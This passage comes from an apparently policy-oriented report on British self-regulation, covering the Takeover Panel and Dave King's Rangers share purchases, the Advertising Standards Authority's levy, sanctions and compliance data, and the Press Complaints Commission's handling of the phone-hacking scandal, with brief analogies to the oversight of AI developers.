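The Court of Appeal kept to this approach even when it thought the Panel had behaved badly. In the Guinness case, reported in 1989, the drinks company complained that the Panel had refused to postpone a hearing about its takeover of Distillers. The court called the decision "insensitive and unwise" but left it in place. It again declined to intervene in the Fayed case of 1992. The judges were legally free to intervene, so the Panel's freedom depended on their continued restraint.

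Kershaw thinks a self-regulator needs to "own" its field in this way, because if companies can take the same dispute to another authority, they will try to use that authority to get round the regulator's rules. He argues that two of the Code's central rules help keep the Panel in charge.

One rule in the Takeover Code forbids a target's directors from frustrating a bid without shareholders' approval. Company law also restricts such tactics by requiring directors to use their powers only for proper purposes. But courts apply that test, so without the Code's rule, judges would have to settle disputes over defensive tactics. The Code's rule applies whatever the directors' motive, and the Panel can enforce it without waiting for a court.

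The 30 per cent rule, which MWB's managers broke, also protects the Panel. Without it, a buyer could gradually take control of a company and never make a bid that complied with the Code. Kershaw expects that bidders would then stop making ordinary bids unless the Panel relaxed its rules on them.

### The European directive and the 2006 Act

From the late 1980s the European Commission proposed common takeover rules that would require Britain to put the Panel on a statutory basis. The Panel resisted for more than a decade. Mukwiri finds that it argued in its 1987 annual report that rules made by legislation would either be less strict or lose their flexibility. It also feared tactical litigation, lawsuits that companies bring to delay or defeat a bid. In 1999 it said that the only way to eliminate the risk was "having no Directive at all".

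The Commission changed its proposals so that they would limit litigation, and the Panel's opposition softened from 2000. The member states adopted the directive in 2004. British regulations gave the Panel an interim legal basis on 20 May 2006, the deadline for putting the directive into effect. The relevant part of the *Companies Act 2006* replaced those regulations in April 2007.

Under the Companies Act 2006, the Panel's rulings are legally binding. The Panel can order people to stop breaking the rules or to pay compensation, and it has new powers to obtain documents and go to court. The official notes to the Act list several protections against tactical litigation. A party has to use the Panel's own appeals process before going to court. A breach of the Code does not create a new right to sue, and nobody can undo a completed takeover because of a breach. The Panel and its staff are immune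 from claims for damages unless they act in bad faith. Ministers intended the Datafin approach to continue.

Mukwiri considers the Panel's fears exaggerated. British judges had long discouraged lawsuits during bids, and a five-year study by Deakin and colleagues had found very few. He suspects the Panel was mainly worried about losing control of policies it had developed. Another lawyer, Ogowewo, agreed that the Act had not greatly increased the scope for tactical lawsuits between companies, but thought the Panel itself was much more open to challenge than people had assumed. Mukwiri was writing soon after the change, so he had few bids to judge by.

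The Panel first used its power to order compensation in the MWB case, when it told three former managers to pay shareholders 40p a share, up to a total of about £33 million plus interest. The shareholders seem unlikely to get most of this. Bloomberg reported that the former chief executive, Richard Balfour-Lynn, was proposing a £2 million arrangement instead, which he called the only practical way to compensate anyone.

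### Dave King and Rangers

The Panel went to court over shares bought by Dave King, a businessman based in South Africa. King had already bought them when Kershaw wrote in 2015 that the Panel's legal powers "have never, and are highly unlikely to ever, be used". Kershaw put the probability at zero.

At the end of 2014 King and three other investors were buying shares in the company that owned Rangers, a Glasgow football club. One of the three, George Letham, reminded King by email that they would have to bid for the whole company if their combined holdings reached 30 per cent. King told his broker to buy more anyway, and the group's holdings reached 34.05 per cent. When the Executive telephoned him in January 2015, King denied having discussed the purchases with Letham in advance. He later said he had deleted his emails and couldn't recover them.

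King's broker, Cantor Fitzgerald, gave the Executive the emails. The Hearings Committee thought that without them it might have been impossible to prove the men had acted together.

In June 2016 the Executive ruled that King must offer 20p for each of the remaining shares. He lost before the Hearings Committee that December and before the Takeover Appeal Board in March 2017, but still made no offer. The Panel then, for the first time, asked a court to enforce one of its rulings. Scotland's Court of Session ordered King to bid in December 2017 and rejected his appeal two months later. The court did not believe his claim that he had no access to money in his family's trusts.

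King soon found the money but had trouble getting the cash confirmation. The money was in South Africa, and the Executive told him that in practice he would have to bring it to Britain before a suitable bank would vouch for it. He suggested Saxo Bank, which had no record of advising on the Code, and the Executive refused to accept it without evidence of relevant experience. In April 2018 the Panel began proceedings for contempt of court. That November, partway through his evidence, King promised the judge that he would arrange a proper offer.

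The offer appeared in January 2019, just over four years after the purchases. The group's shares and those of shareholders who accepted totalled 47.12 per cent, so the offer lapsed and King did not have to buy any. In October the Panel cold-shouldered him for four years. Sky Sports' *Dave King says Rangers unaffected by takeover ruling* reported that he had "no regrets" and expected no effect on the club or his position as chairman.

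Kershaw's prediction was wrong, but his account of why banks comply still holds, because King was not a bank and had no takeover business to protect. In *Disciplining Outsiders in UK Takeover Transactions*, Liptrap and Christie (2019) argue that a cold-shoulder statement has little force against someone like King, who had his own money and no plans for another takeover. They suggest that he might rationally have spent about £1 million on legal costs in the hope that a late offer would attract too few sellers and he would avoid paying £11 million for the shares.

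That calculation probably overstates what he gained from the delay. The Hearings Committee noted that Rangers shares seem to have traded well above 20p until September 2018, when a new share issue diluted them. Few shareholders would have sold to King for 20p in 2015 either. The Committee found no clear evidence that the delay had significantly harmed shareholders, and accepted that King had invested out of love for the club. But he had ignored the Panel for years while his group kept its shares, and other wealthy outsiders could do the same.

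King needed London's financial firms twice. He bought his shares through a London broker, which is how the Executive obtained the emails, and he needed a cash confirmation to make his offer. But he sought the confirmation only because a court had ordered him to bid. Gatekeepers have power only over people who need their services, and the same would be true of any gatekeeper for AI developers.

Liptrap and Christie think the Panel should have threatened something King cared about. It could have frozen his voting rights and required him and his allies to sell some of their shares. He wanted control of Rangers, so this might have worked much sooner than an order to spend money on more shares.

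### Who gains from the Code

Bankers drafted the first Code as a short document. By 2015 it ran to about 300 pages. Kershaw sees a strong case that this growth has benefited financial advisers, because complicated rules give them more to interpret. He is less worried that advisers will tilt the Code towards bidders or targets, since most banks work for both.

The Code clearly favours shareholders over managers. This became controversial after the American food company Kraft took over the British chocolate maker Cadbury in a bid that began as hostile. Cadbury's outgoing chairman, Roger Carr, asked whether the takeover rules were good for Britain in the long term. He considered taking votes away from short-term shareholders during a bid and requiring a bidder to win more than a simple majority.

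The Panel held a consultation and tightened some rules. In 2011, for example, it banned most break fees, which a target promises to pay a bidder if their deal falls through. But Kershaw complains that the Panel never seriously considered giving directors more freedom to resist bids, and that it did not try to gather evidence on how the existing rule affected companies or the economy.

He thinks the Panel has its own interest in that rule, because without the rule the courts would decide many disputes over takeover defences. If he is right, the Panel could protect the rule even when no bank or investor asked it to. Making the Panel more independent of the industry would not solve this problem.

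The Code stops directors from resisting takeovers, and hostile bids have succeeded more often in Britain than in the United States. This is hard to reconcile with the Panel's stated position that the Code is meant neither to help nor to hinder takeovers. The people most likely to object also have little say. Ten business and financial associations each appoint a member of the Hearings Committee, and none of these associations represents employees. A former leader of the Trades Union Congress sat on the committee in 2024, but the Panel itself had chosen him. The Code Committee, which writes the rules, consisted largely of lawyers, investors and company directors. It amended the rule on resisting bids in 2023–24, but the rule still restricts what a target's directors may do.

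## How advertising regulation is funded and enforced

The Takeover Panel nearly failed in its first year, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) nearly failed in its twelfth, when a minister and a senior official publicly attacked it. In 1974 the ASA had ten staff and a budget of £50,000, and it relied for funding on the Advertising Association, the trade body of the industry it was supposed to regulate.

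### The crisis of 1974

Both critics spoke at the Advertising Association's conference in Brighton that May. Shirley Williams was responsible for prices and consumer protection in a new Labour government, and John Methven ran the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), a new public consumer protection body. According to the Association's *Half a century of building more trust in advertising*, Williams said the industry could not be judge and jury of its own code. Methven said that the ASA ran on a shoestring and that hardly anyone had heard of it. The ASA's evidence in the Leveson Inquiry's *History of ad regulation* records that it published no summaries of its rulings until 1973, and even then named only persistent offenders.

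A Labour policy paper of 1972 had already proposed an alternative, a National Consumers' Authority funded by a levy on advertising. The industry had fought off the levy by 1974, but Williams still wanted stronger protection for consumers. Firms compare costs before accepting a code, and the advertising industry could either pay a little for its own regulator or risk paying for one it did not control.

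George Bogle, an executive at Reed Holdings, proposed a voluntary levy of 0.1 per cent on the cost of advertising space. A new body, the Advertising Standards Board of Finance (Asbof), would collect it. Asbof started work on 1 January 1975, within eight months of the conference, and Bogle chaired it until 1990. The ASA's council, which decides cases, gained an independent chairman and a lay majority: eight members came from outside advertising and four from inside.

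In its first year the levy paid for an increase in staff from 10 to 27. Complaints rose from 516 in 1974–75 to 4,086 in 1975–76. The ASA had started to advertise itself, partly in space that publishers gave it free, so more people knew where to complain, which presumably explains most of the rise. The reform dealt with the obscurity that Methven had criticised, but complaint numbers do not show whether advertisements became more honest. In 1978 Gordon Borrie, then head of the OFT, was still calling for faster responses and more effective action against offenders.

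### A levy that hides who pays

An advertiser that spends £1,000 on posters through a media agency, a firm that buys advertising space for clients, is charged an extra £1. Agencies pass these charges to Asbof every quarter. Neither the ASA nor Asbof knows which advertisers pay, according to the ASA's *Our funding*, so ASA staff cannot favour a generous contributor. An advertiser may refuse to pay, but the ASA will still apply the code to it. The press's finance board relied on newspaper publishers, whereas Asbof draws on so many advertisers that no single one could do much damage by withholding its money.

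Having agencies add the levy worked well when most advertising went through them. Now a small business can buy its own advertisements on Google or Instagram, with no agency to add the levy. The Online Advertising Taskforce (2026), a group of ministers, regulators and companies, cited a forecast that British advertisers would spend £46 billion in 2025, four-fifths of it online. A levy of 0.1 per cent on that spending would have raised £46 million. The ASA received £11.1 million from Asbof and its broadcasting counterpart, according to the ASA's *2025 Financial Report*. Its total income was £12.6 million, and it made a small loss for the third year running.

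Large online platforms cover some of the gap. Google started contributing directly in 2020, and Meta and TikTok followed from 2021. In March 2026 Asbof set up a taskforce to find a lasting solution, and Google and Meta provided extra money in the meantime, according to the ASA's *UK advertising leaders set up funding taskforce*.

The ASA knows exactly which companies this money comes from, so the money lacks the levy's main advantage, anonymity. The ASA also relies on those companies to remove advertisements. Asbof hopes to persuade the platforms to collect a levy from advertisers who buy from them directly, which would spread the cost widely again.

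### From complaint to ruling

The ASA puts the burden of proof on the advertiser. In a case from CMS Law-Now's *ASA Adjudications Snapshot* (2016), a retailer advertised a frame at what looked like a large discount from its usual price. The retailer had never sold the frame and had meant the higher figure as a recommended retail price. Its only evidence was a screenshot of another company offering the frame for £999.99, and that company no longer sold it. The ASA upheld the complaint.

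The complainant did not have to show what the frame was worth. Advertisers must hold documents that support any factual claim they make, and an advertiser without them loses even if the claim is true. The ASA therefore does not have to investigate the facts itself, which would be difficult because it has no legal power to demand documents.

Under the ASA's *Non-broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures*, revised in May 2026, anyone can complain free of charge, normally within three months of the advertisement's last appearance. Staff first consider whether the advertisement may have broken the code and how much harm it could do. They can close the case, advise the advertiser, or settle the matter informally if the advertiser agrees to change or withdraw the advertisement.

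If staff at the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) open a formal investigation into a misleading claim, the advertiser normally has seven working days to reply. It must supply full copies of any research it relies on, because a summary is not usually enough. Staff then draft a recommendation, and both sides have five working days to comment. The ASA Council decides the case on paper, without a hearing, and can reject the staff's recommendation. Two-thirds of its twelve members have no background in advertising. The ASA usually publishes the ruling within two weeks and leaves it online for five years.

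Either side can ask for a review within 21 days. Asbof and its broadcasting counterpart appoint the Independent Reviewer, who looks for important new evidence or a substantial flaw in the ruling or the process. The Reviewer can send a case back to the Council but cannot overrule it. The ruling normally stands during the review.

The ASA's weak point is speed. Its target for a case about a misleading claim is 115 working days, more than five months, whereas the Takeover Panel restricted Spire's bidder two days after the improper share sale became public. Many advertising campaigns will have finished before the ASA rules. It can tell an advertiser to suspend an advertisement during an investigation only in exceptional circumstances, and it cannot impose fines. Suppose a company makes £50,000 from a false claim during a four-week campaign (the figures are invented). If the ASA rules against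 it four months later, the company has to promise not to repeat the claim, but it keeps the £50,000.

### How media owners punish offenders

An advertiser that loses a case must promise in writing to change or withdraw the advertisement. If it refuses, the case can go to the compliance team of the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), the industry committee that writes the code. According to CAP, the team typically gives the advertiser only another 24 hours, because it has already had the whole investigation to prepare.

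The team can then send media owners an Ad Alert asking them to withhold space until CAP confirms that the advertisement complies, as the DMA's *The CAP code* explains. The trade associations that belong to CAP have agreed to seek compliance through their members, including newspapers and poster companies. These members usually mention the code in their terms and conditions, which gives them contractual grounds to refuse an advertisement.

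A newspaper that refuses an advertisement loses a sale, but it can offer the space to someone else. It also benefits when readers believe the advertisements it prints. A bank that refuses a takeover client probably gives up much more money, and it also has to consider the Financial Conduct Authority's rules. Media owners outside broadcasting have no equivalent legal duty to obey the ASA, so their cooperation is better evidence than the banks' of what an industry will do voluntarily.

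The ASA describes how other CAP members can penalise offenders. The Royal Mail can withdraw its bulk discount, which may make a direct-mail campaign unaffordable. Poster companies can insist on checking an offender's posters in advance for up to two years. The first advertiser to face this was a public body, the Commission for Racial Equality, in 1998. CAP can also ask its members to disqualify an advertisement from industry awards, which punishes the agency that made it as well as the client.

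### The legal backstop

The regulations that gave the ASA a legal backstop in 1988 followed a European directive on misleading advertising. The ASA made its first referral to the OFT in 1989, over claims for a slimming product called Speedslim. The OFT obtained a court injunction forbidding the claims.

Trading Standards, the local officials who enforce consumer law, took over this work from the Office of Fair Trading in 2013, and it remained a specialist job. A joint team for Buckinghamshire and Surrey now handles referrals from the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), with funding from a national body, according to National Trading Standards' *Work with the Advertising Standards Authority*. The ASA explains that it chooses which cases to refer, but the team decides whether to investigate. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and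 Industrial Strategy* lists possible results including prosecution and undertakings, in which traders formally promise to stop.

The ASA publishes the names of advertisers it has referred, but neither its annual report for 2025 nor its mid-year report gives a total. If referrals are as rare as the ASA says, the deterrent may be strong, because an advertiser that expects to lose in court will probably give in first. But referrals could also be rare because the ASA is reluctant to make them, or doubts that Trading Standards has time for them. In 2024 the consumer organisation Which? sent questions to all 187 Trading Standards services in England, Scotland and Wales. It found "significant deficiencies in the way data is collected" and other shortcomings, though this concerned the service as a whole and not the specialist team.

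The backstop also covers only part of the code. Under the ASA's *Case Handling Principles*, the Buckinghamshire and Surrey team deals with misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair advertising. If a poster is offensive but not unfair in the legal sense, the ASA has to rely on the poster companies.

Large companies now face a second public authority, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed the CMA to decide that a firm has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Previously, the CMA had to go to court. Herrington Carmichael's *ASA ad bans* describes referral to the CMA as an option in severe cases.

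The CMA enforces the law, not the ASA's code, but a claim that misleads consumers may well break both. The CMA can act without a referral from the ASA, and anyone designing a legal backstop for AI testing would also have to decide whether to require one. The threat of a large fine from the CMA should make companies take an ASA investigation more seriously. But if Kershaw is right that a self-regulator needs to own its field, that threat could also weaken the ASA, because companies may start to treat the CMA's view as the one that matters. For now the two cooperate, for example on claims about solar power and sustainable fashion.

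### Television, radio and snack bars

The law has regulated broadcast advertising since commercial television began in 1955. The ASA has overseen it for Ofcom since 2004, and broadcasters' licences require them to enforce ASA rulings. Two clearance bodies, Clearcast for television and Radiocentre for radio, check the vast majority of commercials before they air. A dishonest commercial therefore has to pass clearance and be accepted by a broadcaster that could be fined for airing it.

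Parliament has since given the ASA more work of this kind. Since January 2026 the law has banned paid online advertisements for identifiable "less healthy" food and drink products, with exemptions for smaller businesses and advertising that shows only a brand. The ASA applies the ban in partnership with Ofcom. In December it upheld a complaint from the Obesity Health Alliance about an Instagram advertisement for Mars Wrigley's KIND snacks, according to Business Quarter's *ASA ruling exposes interactive advertising risks* (2026). The case concerned product details that customers could see after interacting with the advertisement.

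Even if Mars Wrigley obeys every ruling like this, its compliance will be weak evidence for voluntary regulation, because ignoring a ruling could mean breaking the law. Since 2004, the ASA's record has increasingly mixed voluntary compliance with compliance backed by law. Its work on posters and newspapers is a fairer test of what an industry can achieve with only a distant legal threat, and its work online is the hardest test.

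### Advertising without a media owner

A company can make a false claim on its own website without buying advertising space from anyone. By 2007 the internet was the second most complained-about medium, but nearly two-thirds of those complaints concerned companies' own websites, which the ASA did not then regulate. The industry asked the ASA to regulate these sites, and it began doing so in March 2011.

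An Ad Alert is no use against such a shop, but the ASA can name the shop on a page designed to appear when people search for it, and can buy search advertisements that warn customers. It can ask search engines to drop the shop's paid advertisements if they link to the offending claim, and ask social media companies to remove the shop's posts. It can also list influencers who repeatedly hide that they are advertising, and run warnings about them on the platforms they use.

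These newer sanctions matter because most corrections now involve unpaid material, which refusing to sell space would not affect. The ASA's *Mid-year report 2025* (2025) shows that unpaid material made up 84 per cent of the advertisements the ASA got amended or withdrawn in the first half of 2025. A frontier developer that releases an AI model through its own website is in a similar position to the shop.

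Online platforms are the nearest equivalent to a newspaper's advertising department. For a year from June 2022, ten companies, including Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok, tried out the ASA's *Intermediary and Platform Principles*. They agreed to tell advertisers about the code, require compliance in their contracts, and help when an advertiser refused to change a paid advertisement. Several still voluntarily remove advertisements when CAP notifies them of a clear-cut breach.

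The ASA planned to make a fuller version permanent in 2026, and the Online Advertising Taskforce expected it to launch from the summer. Mondaq's *What we learned from the ASA's Guy Parker in our GALA keynote* (2026) reports that Parker, the ASA's chief executive, said in April that the principles would be final later in the year. Platforms would act as "back-stop" enforcers against advertisers who repeatedly break the code, and would account to the ASA for how they do it.

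This would give the ASA something closer to the gatekeepers it has in print, but with two gaps. The pilot covered only paid advertisements that platforms place automatically. It left out influencers and companies' own websites and posts, even though those sites and other unpaid space attracted the most complaints. The principles are also voluntary for the platforms, and the ASA cannot threaten Google the way Ofcom can threaten a television station's licence.

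The ASA does not investigate scam advertisements, reasoning that criminals who ignore the law will also ignore a code. It sends alerts to platforms instead. It issued 93 in the first half of 2025, and platforms responded to 98 per cent of them within 24 hours. The government has chosen to address scam advertisements through legislation. Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Ofcom published a draft code under the Online Safety Act with nearly 40 measures for large platforms, such as stopping banned scammers from opening new accounts. Platforms will have a legal duty to tackle scam advertisements once the code is in force.

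### What the compliance figures count

The ASA's monitoring system scanned nearly 60 million online advertisements in 2025, according to the ASA's annual report. RPC's *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives 28 million for the year before. Software collects advertisements from search engines, social media and other sites and flags possible breaches, which staff then review. The total measures how much the ASA can look at without waiting for a complaint. It does not measure how many advertisements broke the rules or how many breaches the software missed.

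Advertisers or platforms amended or removed 22,383 advertisements that year as a result of the ASA's work. Dividing this by 60 million gives about 0.04 per cent, but that is not the share of advertisements that broke the rules, because some of the 22,383 came from complaints rather than scanning and the ASA does not act on every possible breach.

Only 197 of the advertisements amended or withdrawn in the first half of the year were for anything other than prescription-only medicines, down 91 per cent on a year earlier. Unless the second half was very different, these medicines account for nearly all of the annual total of 22,383. Advertising them to the public is illegal, and the ASA can act quickly once it has decided what counts as advertising them. In July 2025, for example, it banned a HealthExpress advertisement that showed part of an injection pen and mentioned a "once-a-week" treatment.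 Staff can use a ruling like that to have similar advertisements removed without a new investigation. This work is useful, but it is quite different from persuading ordinary companies to obey a voluntary code.

Only a check on a defined group of advertisements can produce a compliance rate, and the ASA's results vary enormously.

| Advertisements checked | Share that complied |
|---|---|
| General compliance surveys | More than 97% |
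| Paid online alcohol advertisements, early 2025 | 96% |
| Influencers on Instagram, 2021 | 35% |
| Influencers on Instagram and TikTok, 2025 | 57% |

For the alcohol study, the ASA collected nearly 6,000 paid advertisements, used AI language models to assess them against the rules and had its staff review any that looked doubtful. The overall figure was high, but nearly half of the advertisements for alcohol-free drinks raised possible issues, often because they did not state the alcohol content clearly.

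For the influencer study, software flagged advertisements among 50,000 pieces of content from 509 accounts, and staff checked a sample of the flagged posts. Of that sample, 57 per cent followed the disclosure rules, 9 per cent used unclear labels and 34 per cent had no disclosure. The true share of hidden advertising could be higher, because the software may miss posts by influencers who hide payments well. The study tested only disclosure, so a properly labelled post could still have contained a false claim. The improvement since 2021 is encouraging but approximate, because the earlier study did not include TikTok.

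Even so, the contrast with alcohol is large. Drinks companies that advertise have brands to protect and need platforms to sell them ad space, whereas an influencer can post a paid recommendation without buying ad space.

None of these studies tests whether advertisers comply after losing a ruling. The best evidence is in the ASA's mid-year report, which lists 97 per cent of its formal investigations as "enforced", up from 92 per cent a year earlier. The ASA published 112 rulings in those six months, so if both figures cover the same cases, only three or four advertisers failed to comply. That is a strong result for a regulator that cannot fine anyone, but the ASA assessed its own work and the report does not define "enforced". Advertisers also lose little by complying when the campaign has already finished.

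### Are the sanctions too weak?

Lawyers who advise advertisers tend to describe the ASA's powers in modest terms. The law firm DWF's *ASA rulings round up* (2024) calls bad publicity the ASA's primary sanction. One case it discusses involved Lark Holdings, which advertised a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder with no sign of qualified medical supervision. The ASA found that the advertisement discouraged people from seeking essential treatment. DWF uses the case to explain that the ASA's compliance team takes over when an advertiser does not reply. Mondaq's *Introduction to advertising law* contrasts the ASA's reliance on publicity with the wider powers of Trading Standards and the CMA.

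Critics can argue that a little-known company has little reputation to lose, and that a company that has already made its money may not mind a critical ruling months later. Some want the state to deal with the platforms directly. Johnson (2026), in *The right to a healthy online environment*, reviewed the food-marketing policies of twelve platforms and concluded that governments should regulate the advertising on them. Johnson considers the Online Safety Act too narrow for this and prefers a general duty of care, as in European Union law.

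The ASA replies that the vast majority of advertisers follow its rulings, largely because ignoring rules that protect consumers can seriously damage their reputation. It adds that it often rules publicly against the biggest companies in Britain. This is persuasive for household names, which have the most to lose from bad publicity and would be an attractive target for the CMA, but much less so for a small online seller that can close one website and open another. Dave King's long defiance of the Takeover Panel exposed the same weakness.

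The ASA has tried to compensate for the lack of fines by finding bad advertisements sooner. In 2012 it spent 5 per cent of its regulatory resources on looking for problems itself and 67 per cent on complaints. By the end of 2025 it was spending 45 per cent on looking for problems and 38 per cent on complaints. If an advertisement disappears within days, the advertiser has less time to profit from it, so the lack of a fine matters less.

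But faster removal makes the ASA more dependent on a few large companies. It uses data from Google's and Meta's advertising archives for monitoring and relies on platforms to take advertisements down. Google and Meta are also helping to fund it while it looks for a replacement for the old levy. In 1974 the industry moved the ASA's funding away from a single trade association to protect its independence. A levy on the platforms' customers would similarly move its funding away from Google and Meta, but only if the platforms agree to collect it.

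## Why the Press Complaints Commission failed

The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) had to judge the same publishers that paid for it, whereas the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) can rule against almost any advertiser without endangering its income. The PCC opened in January 1991, and most national newspapers took part for the next twenty years. In July 2011, the Guardian reported that the News of the World, a Sunday tabloid, had hacked into the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. Within days the prime minister, his deputy and the leader of the opposition had all said that the PCC had failed.

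The prime minister, David Cameron, set up the Leveson Inquiry that month. Its official report is Leveson's *Leveson Inquiry* (2012). In the chapter *The Press Complaints Commission and its Effectiveness*, the judge warned against treating the scandal as a complete surprise. He thought the PCC's weakness had been visible almost from the start. If he was right, a voluntary regulator can last for two decades without doing its job.

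### How the PCC handled a complaint

The Leveson Inquiry's *Self-Regulation of the Press* describes who could complain to the Press Complaints Commission (PCC). If a newspaper reported that a shopkeeper had been to prison, and he said it had the wrong man, he could complain free of charge. The PCC's rules required complaints to come from the person affected or someone acting for them, so a stranger who disliked the article could not complain.

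A complaints officer checked that the complaint fell under the Editors' Code of Practice and wrote to the editor, who had seven days to answer. The officer then passed letters between the two sides, acting as both investigator and conciliator. If the newspaper offered a correction and the complainant accepted it, the case was over. If they could not agree, the Commission decided the case. For some years the Commission had seven editors and ten lay members, according to Prospect's *Phone Hacking*.

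When the PCC ruled against a newspaper, the newspaper was supposed to print the critical adjudication. The chairman could also send the editor a letter of admonishment or refer the editor to the publisher, and staff could ask what the newspaper had done to avoid a repeat. The PCC could not fine anyone or enforce a ruling that an editor ignored.

The PCC also could not demand documents, so neither side had to disclose papers that might damage its own case. It could hold hearings and question people in person, but it never held one, and in 2010 it argued that hearings might make the system less free and fair. If a complainant and a reporter gave different accounts of an interview, the PCC might decline to decide between them. The Leveson Inquiry noted other cases in which the PCC rejected a complaint for lack of evidence, although key documents might have settled the matter.

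Like the PCC, the ASA has no power to demand documents, but it puts the burden of proof on the advertiser, whereas a newspaper that withheld documents from the PCC might win. Newspapers sometimes have a good reason to withhold documents, such as a promise to protect a source, but the industry could still have put more of the burden of proof on editors without help from Parliament.

### What it did well

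Leveson praised the PCC's 16 staff, who ran a helpline day and night. Most people whose complaints ended in a settlement were satisfied with it. A settlement was also free, whereas suing a newspaper could be very expensive.

The PCC was also good at calling off photographers. After three-year-old Madeleine McCann disappeared in Portugal in 2007, the press kept taking pictures that included her younger twin brother and sister. Her father, Gerry McCann, told the inquiry that this quickly stopped once the family contacted the PCC.

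The PCC could pass such a request to a single newspaper or to all newspapers and broadcasters at once, which probably helps explain why these requests worked. An editor who calls off his photographers alone leaves the pictures to his rivals, but if everyone receives the same request, nobody gains by obeying it less than the others. Any editor who ignores the request also reveals this by publishing the pictures.

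The PCC's guidance to journalists had mixed results. Leveson had the impression that reporting on mental health had improved, partly because of the PCC's guidance and training. In 2011 the PCC endorsed a style guide by the campaign group Trans Media Watch on transgender and intersex people. Helen Belcher of that group told the inquiry that the guide's impact appeared to be "extremely limited".

The PCC was much less helpful to the McCanns in dealing with what newspapers wrote about them. They took legal action, and in March 2008 the publisher of the Daily Express and Daily Star paid £550,000 in libel damages for articles that falsely suggested they were responsible for their daughter's death. The editor of the Daily Express was a member of the PCC when his newspaper printed the articles.

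### Who paid and who chose the chairman

In 1990 the publishers' trade associations set up the Press Standards Board of Finance (PressBoF) to fund the PCC. PressBoF collected voluntary subscriptions from publishers and negotiated the PCC's budget. It also appointed the PCC's chairman on whatever terms it chose and could end the appointment. A committee of serving editors and executives, formally part of PressBoF, wrote the Editors' Code.

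PressBoF denied controlling the PCC and pointed out that it had never turned down a request for extra money. Leveson was not persuaded, because the PCC knew how hard it would be to ask for more. He adopted the view of Roy Greenslade, a journalism professor and former editor of the Daily Mirror, who had accused PressBoF of "string pulling". Greenslade thought PressBoF did not interfere in individual cases and had no need to, because the PCC's leaders knew they depended on the people they were regulating.

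In 2010 PressBoF asked the PCC's director, Stephen Abell, to review its finances. The review found that the PCC was considerably underfunded. Its work had grown over five years, but its income had not risen in real terms. Baroness Buscombe, who chaired the PCC from 2009 to 2011, called the shortage of money "a fundamental problem". The PCC had 16 staff, while the Advertising Standards Authority had 27 in 1975, the first year of its levy. Leveson accepted that newspapers were also under financial pressure, but he concluded that the PCC could barely afford to handle complaints and had no money left to investigate the industry.

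The choice of chairman also suited publishers. In 1995 the head of PressBoF informally approached Lord Wakeham, a former Conservative minister who had chaired the government committee that rejected a statutory press tribunal. Wakeham told the inquiry that the industry wanted a chairman "with a bit of clout", who could prevent statutory control by raising standards. He persuaded editors to tighten the Code, particularly on privacy after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, in 1997. Later appointments were more formal, but an advertisement for the post in 2011 still required a commitment to self-regulation, which would have excluded applicants who said it was failing.

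The ASA is also funded by its industry, and an industry committee writes its code. Buscombe told the inquiry that PressBoF was much more "hands on" about spending than Asbof, which collects the advertising levy. The share each funder contributed probably mattered more. If, hypothetically, ten publishers each provided a tenth of the PCC's budget, any one of them could cut its income by 10 per cent by leaving. No single advertiser could reduce the ASA's income that much.

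### Editors judging editors

Leveson also objected to serving editors sitting on the PCC. They left the room when it discussed their own newspapers or others in the same group. But the PCC tried to follow its earlier decisions, so an editor who voted to condemn a rival for printing a private photograph might also be restricting what his own newspaper could print later.

Lord Grade, a broadcasting executive and lay member of the PCC, testified that the editors on the commission were often the first to condemn a clear breach and had sometimes strengthened its criticism. Leveson accepted this, but he thought that having editors on the commission still gave them too much influence and would look biased to a reasonable complainant. Ofcom, which regulates broadcasters, relied on former journalists and executives for expertise, and nobody then working in the industry sat on the board that judged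 programmes.

The Takeover Panel's record is a problem for this argument. Bankers help to run it and decide its cases, yet most of the City obeys it. This may be because most banks work for both bidders and targets, and so want rules that are fair to both. Newspapers, by contrast, were always the subject of complaints to the PCC, so even editors who disliked one another intensely could agree that it should allow newspapers to print more.

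Leveson also found that the PCC sometimes lobbied for the press, including for its commercial interests, and rarely did as much for people the press had wronged. He considered a "profound lack of any functional or meaningful independence from the industry" central to the PCC's failure. The phone-hacking inquiries severely tested the PCC's independence, because it had to decide whether to believe one of the country's largest newspapers.

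### The first hacking inquiry, 2007

Phone hacking meant listening to someone's voicemail without permission, often by dialling in and entering a default PIN the owner had never changed. In January 2007 a court jailed Clive Goodman, the royal editor of the News of the World, and Glenn Mulcaire, a private investigator, for hacking the phones of royal staff. The newspaper's editor, Andy Coulson, resigned.

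Mulcaire had also admitted hacking five other people, among them a model, a politician and the head of the footballers' trade union. A royal editor had no obvious interest in any of them. At sentencing, the judge said Mulcaire had dealt with others at the newspaper's parent company over those five, not with Goodman.

The PCC then began its own inquiry. It did not want to repeat the work of the police, so it mainly asked how the News of the World had let this happen and how newspapers could prevent it in future. It put its questions to the new editor, Colin Myler, who had not worked there at the time. It decided not to question Coulson because he was no longer an editor. The PCC would have lost nothing by asking him, even if he had refused to answer.

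Myler told the PCC that only one of the newspaper's journalists had been involved. According to Full Fact's *Leveson Report*, the PCC accepted that "one rogue reporter" was to blame. In May 2007 it reported finding no evidence of a wider conspiracy and recommended clearer contracts and better training. The judge had said something different, and the PCC could have noticed this without any legal powers.

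### The second inquiry, 2009

In July 2009 Nick Davies of the Guardian reported that the publisher of the News of the World had paid more than £1 million to settle legal actions. *Guardian, Davies and Media Standards Trust challenge PCC's phone hacking report* explains that the cases had threatened to expose journalists' use of private investigators to hack public figures' phones. It was hard to see why the company would pay so much to keep the cases quiet if Goodman had been the only journalist involved.

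The Guardian also gave a committee of MPs a copy of a 2005 email in which another News of the World reporter sent Mulcaire the transcripts of 35 voicemail messages, "for Neville". Neville Thurlbeck was the News of the World's chief reporter.

The PCC now asked whether the newspaper had misled it in 2007 and whether journalists were still hacking phones. It went back to Myler, who again assured it that there was no evidence against anyone else. It also contacted the Guardian. In November it reported that it had found nothing to suggest that hacking had been widespread or that the newspaper had misled it. It added that the Guardian's stories "did not quite live up to the dramatic billing they were initially given", as quoted in Index on Censorship's *Buscombe "regrets" PCC phone hacking report*.

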